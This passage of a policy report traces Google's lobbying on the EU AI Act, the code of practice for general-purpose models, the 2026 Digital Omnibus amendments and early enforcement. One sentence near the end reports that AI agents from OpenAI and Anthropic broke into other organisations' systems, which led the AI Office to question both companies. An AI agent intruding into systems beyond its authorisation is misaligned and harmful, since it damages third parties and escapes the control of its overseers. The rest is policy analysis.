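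Google now has duties too, which it did not have under the 2021 proposal. It must tell the company what the model can and cannot do, though it may protect its trade secrets. Under Article 25, the two firms must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs. If the model is above the compute threshold, Google must also look for risks to fundamental rights that could spread through many products. A bias against some groups of applicants might well be such a risk.

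If the model is below the threshold, however, Google does not have to check its training data for bias, which Article 28b would have required. It only has to document what it did. This resembles the split Mozilla proposed in 2022, but without the conformity assessment Mozilla wanted for the model itself.

Article 25 also covers an employer that does without the software company. If it takes a general chatbot and makes it rank applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. The chatbot's original provider then has to help with information and access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. (The EU amended the article in July 2026 to say what this help includes, such as telling the new provider about known failures.)

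### Google's requests and the outcome

| Google's request | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No duties for builders outside high-risk uses | Article 53 applies to general-purpose models whatever their use | Refused |
| No copyright disclosure | Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Refused |
| Transparency duties only for deepfakes | People must also learn when they are dealing with a chatbot | Refused |
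| Performance tests instead of compute thresholds | Capabilities are the test, but compute creates a presumption | Partly met |
| A code of practice for the most advanced models | A code exists, but as a way to meet binding duties | Partly met |
| No reporting of environmental impact | Energy use goes into the documentation for regulators, not to the public | Partly met |
| No separate tier for systems "at scale" | No such tier | Met |
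| No compulsory external testing | Providers may do the required tests themselves | Met |

Google had been making the first request in various forms since 2022, but did not get it. The last request was probably its most valuable success, although the Commission can demand access to a model to run its own evaluation and fine a provider that refuses.

In February 2023 Schyns had called it "highly unlikely" that the trilogues would produce strict obligations for general-purpose AI. She was wrong about the largest models, whose providers now have binding safety duties backed by large fines. She was closer to right about the rest, whose providers mainly have to document and disclose. Shortly before the Parliament's vote, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two partner groups still maintained that the Act "largely exempted" general-purpose AI. That is a fair comparison with high-risk systems,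 but it is misleading about Google's position, because Google was one of the few companies the stricter rules were meant to cover.

### How much of this was lobbying?

Companies had far better access than anyone else. The Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023: 84 with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups, and one with academics. Google had the most, with ten. Even so, it lost on copyright and on its main request.

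Academic work has not settled whether lobbying influenced the Act. Padeiro's master's thesis, *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), examined how Google and four other large technology companies lobbied the Council. His confidential interviews with policymakers there are valuable because the Council publishes so little. However, Padeiro writes that the study "assumes the existence and influence of lobbying", so it cannot test whether the lobbying had any influence. *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (Loehr, 2022) used computer-assisted text analysis instead of interviews to study the influence of interest groups through the Commission's public consultation. This removes the risk that lobbyists or officials will flatter themselves, but similar wording can also mean that a lawmaker already agreed with the group. The study was also finished before ChatGPT came out, so it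 could not cover the negotiations that produced the rules for general-purpose models.

The strongest evidence that lobbying influenced the Act concerns external testing. In October negotiators were considering independent auditors for the top tier, but in December they left them out. Google and Microsoft had both argued against outside experts, as had the US government, whose "suggested edits" in August would have required such experts to be only "sufficiently" independent. These requests came before the change and match it closely. Negotiators may simply have been convinced by the shortage of testers and standards, which was real. In that case the lobbying worked because it was right on this point. The documents do not show which company or government made the difference.

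Europe's own AI companies contributed a good deal to the resistance in November. Mistral AI, a French start-up founded in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks. Its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister with access to President Macron, wrote that the Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models. He also helped start an open letter against the rules, which 150 European companies signed. Germany's Aleph Alpha had recently raised $500 million. The Observatory points out that Mistral's founders came from Google and Meta and that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had invested in the company. These ties do not show that Mistral was acting for Google, and Mistral had an obvious interest of its own in light rules.

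The final text also suits Mistral better than Google. Article 28b would have required every provider of a foundation model to deal with foreseeable risks, but the final Act requires this only of providers of models with systemic risk. Mistral, with eighteen employees, could expect to stay below the compute threshold for a while, and it could avoid half the basic duties by releasing its models as open source. Google had argued against the threshold, and it sold access to its leading models without releasing them openly. Most of the relief negotiators granted between June and December therefore went to companies smaller than Google.

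## Google under the rules for general-purpose models, 2025–2026

The Act left many details of the rules for model builders to a code of practice. Article 55, for instance, requires Google to assess the systemic risks of its largest models but does not list those risks or specify how to test for them. In 2023 Google had asked for a voluntary code instead of legal duties. The Act included both, so Google began lobbying over the code's wording.

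### How the experts wrote the code

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in September 2024. They produced three drafts and missed a 2 May 2025 deadline before the Commission published the final version on 10 July. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

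Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but regulators may look more closely at companies that do not sign, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is meant to help providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones", a phrase quoted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul Weiss.

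More than 1,000 people and organisations wanted to take part in the drafting, and the AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that they did not all get the same access. Model developers, including Google, had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees.

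The other 350 or so organisations, among them publishers, small firms, academics and rights groups, could not attend these workshops. Insiders said they never received the minutes they had been promised. At the general meetings they could send in questions beforehand and vote on other people's questions, but could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, where they were told that only minor changes were still possible.

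Google also complained about the process. At a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it said model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". This was true by head count, with a few dozen developers and hundreds of other stakeholders. But the developers could talk to the drafters, while most of the others could do little more than vote on questions.

Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, published by Euronews, reports that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same channels. The claim about channels is difficult to reconcile with workshops that only one group could attend.

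The investigation also found that the consultants who supported the AI Office had ties to model builders. Google was a corporate member of one of them, the think tank CEPS. These ties are weaker evidence, because insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments.

### Google's requests and the final code

Google and Microsoft sent EU governments confidential papers arguing that the code's requirements "go beyond the scope of the AI Act". Both asked the drafters, in identical wording, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that providers must check for to an optional list. The third draft made this change. The Observatory concludes from the wording that the two companies had coordinated, though they could also have copied it from a trade association.

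Copyright was even more contentious. The second draft required providers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof". The third draft only required providers to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about such datasets. Political pressure was also growing. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google criticised the code, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden".

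The investigation came out before the final code, which was not simply weaker than the third draft:

| Subject | Google's position | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Make the check optional | Not among the four risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess |
| Datasets from third parties | No due diligence | No such measure |
| Collecting text from the web | No duty to prove lawful access | Crawlers must not get round paywalls and must avoid known piracy sites |
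| External testing | Not compulsory (2023) | Required for models with systemic risk, with exceptions |

The four risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they judge for themselves whether a risk is systemic. If Google's model is biased against some groups of job applicants, Google makes the first decision about whether that bias is a systemic risk.

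Google lost part of what it had won on external testing in December 2023. The Act lets providers do the required tests themselves, but a company that signs the code agrees to bring in independent evaluators as well. It doesn't need them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception addresses the shortage of testers that Google pointed out in 2023.

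### Google signs and Meta refuses

On 30 July 2025, three days before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, Google announced that it would sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. In the statement, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Kent Walker hoped that the code would give Europeans access to "secure, first-rate AI tools" as these became available. He said that prompt deployment mattered because AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to Europe's economy by 2034. He thought the final version of the code was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first.

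Walker was still concerned that the Act and the code could slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe. He cited rules that depart from EU copyright law, slower approvals, and requirements that would make companies reveal trade secrets. He promised to work with the AI Office to keep the code "proportionate" and said Google would argue for a "pro-innovation approach".

The copyright complaint also appears in the lobbying papers. EU law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out, and Google believed that the code required more than this. It is less clear what the remark about approvals refers to, because the Act does not require providers to get approval before releasing a model.

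Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Gulf Today, *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta*, 2025). Google signed despite having made nearly the same objection in private. It accepted the whole code (MLex, *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models*, 2025), whereas Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security (Stieffatre, *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*).

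Signing the code of practice was a real commitment for Google, especially on external testing. It also gave Google a recognised way to comply with the Act, on terms that Google had helped to soften. Signing did not mean accepting the Act itself, which binds Meta just as much as Google even though Meta did not sign.

### Google's public line after signing

In October 2025, Walker returned to Brussels to open a Politico summit on competitiveness. He asked for regulation that was "focused, aligned and balanced", and said that Europe should fill gaps in existing law instead of writing "sweeping rules". He also said governments should "oversee outputs, not inputs". He did not mention the code Google had agreed to sign that summer, or repeat his 2023 statement that AI was too important not to regulate.

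A law that followed Walker's principle of focusing on outputs would probably not include the Act's duties to document training and to publish a summary of the training content, since both concern inputs.

In November 2025, Debbie Weinstein, Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, repeated the company's earlier position in a speech to business leaders and policymakers, saying that "AI must be regulated - but it should be regulated well" (Weinstein (2025), in *Building Europe’s AI future, together*). She wanted a clear regime for training models "based on existing regulation". She said that several products, including Google's own AI Overviews and AI Mode, had reached Europe late, but she did not say which laws had delayed them.

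In June 2026 Google argued in a paper on AI governance that training on public web pages should remain "fair use", a doctrine of American copyright law. It cited opt-outs, takedowns and paid deals for specialised content as protection for publishers (Southern, 2026, *Google Defends AI Training As Fair Use In Governance Paper*). That August, as enforcement began in the EU, Google was among the American companies that promised to follow the Act to the letter, according to the Polish magazine PC Format (*Nowe uprawnienia UE w ramach AI Act*, 2026).

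### The Digital Omnibus

Both speakers also supported the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Before the proposal came out, Walker called the plans encouraging "provided we include meaningful simplifications and account for all sizes of business", and urged his audience to send the Commission their views. The condition about size matters because relief limited to small firms would not have helped Google. Weinstein called the published proposal "a step in the right direction" and asked for "bigger, and more significant strides".

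The amendments to the AI Act have been in force since 27 July 2026 and mainly delay existing rules. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendments also ban systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, and extend the AI Office's role in enforcement (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

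The basic duties on general-purpose models stayed as they were. The European Commission listed the changes in its proposal, and none of them removed or postponed a duty on model providers. The political deal of May 2026 did not delay those duties either, TechStory reported. (The clarified duty to help a firm that turns a system into a high-risk one, mentioned earlier, slightly adds to what Google may have to do.)

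A software company that sells a recruitment tool built on Google's model has none of the Act's high-risk duties until December 2027, while Google's duties as the model's builder already apply. In 2022 Google wanted all the duties to fall on companies like this one and none on itself.

The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This is simpler for Google, which now deals with one office in Brussels instead of a separate authority in each country for a chatbot that runs on its Gemini model. Supervision may not be gentler, though, since the AI Office probably has more technical expertise than most national authorities.

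### Who shaped the amendment?

In January 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals with the positions of large technology companies and their associations, and concluded that the Commission had adopted key messages from Google, Microsoft and Meta (*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*, 2026). They also reported that a few days after the proposals came out, Google France's head of public affairs attended a dinner in Strasbourg hosted by six members of the European Parliament from the far-right Rassemblement National. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, invited Google to reply, and its page *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* records no response.

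A comparison of texts can show that the Commission and the companies agreed, but not who persuaded whom. The analysis covers data protection as well as AI, and its conclusion does not carry over easily to general-purpose models, whose builders got little relief. The delay for high-risk systems fits Weinstein's request for more time to prepare, but the Commission had already proposed it when she spoke. The Commission also had its own reason for the delay, which was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late.

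The two groups calculate that the digital sector's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies, puts the combined 2025 lobbying spending of Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million. None of these figures is for the AI Act alone.

Google's lobbying in Brussels continued after the amendment. Around the start of October 2026, it hosted a reception to mark Ireland's presidency of the Council, and protesters stood across the street. At the time, a leaked proposal on AI and personal data was drawing criticism of Ireland's closeness to the industry (The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026)).

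### Enforcement since August 2026

No one could enforce Google's duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures, restrict a model's sale and impose fines. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also fine a company just for refusing an information request. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

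Firms that build on someone else's model can now report the model's provider through a confidential channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The recruitment software company could use this channel if Google withheld information that the company is entitled to under the Act.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release (*L'UE demande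 aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. It is not publicly known whether Google was one of them. Virkkunen would not name the recipients, and Google did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked. Virkkunen said that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions, which might suggest Google. But she also said the Commission had not sent requests to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal inquiries.

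Press reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had questioned both companies after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer. Draft procedural rules that appeared the same month would give the Commission five years to fine a provider, and certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, 2026). The draft is not aimed at Google in particular, and no case against the company under the AI Act had become public by early December 2026.

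Google's most serious legal risk over AI in Europe that autumn came from copyright law. The Hungarian publisher Like Company had sued over Gemini's use of its news articles, and on 3 November an adviser to the EU's highest court advised on the case in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). He said Gemini may infringe publishers' rights if its answers reproduce recognisable parts of their articles, or if it bypasses paywalls to produce those answers, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *EU Court Advisor Warns Google AI Chatbot May Breach Copyright Rules* (2026).

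Szpunar was more favourable to Google on training. He considered the questions about it hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He discussed them anyway and found that applying the text and data mining exception to training would neither conflict with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harm rightsholders. The judges do not have to follow his opinion.
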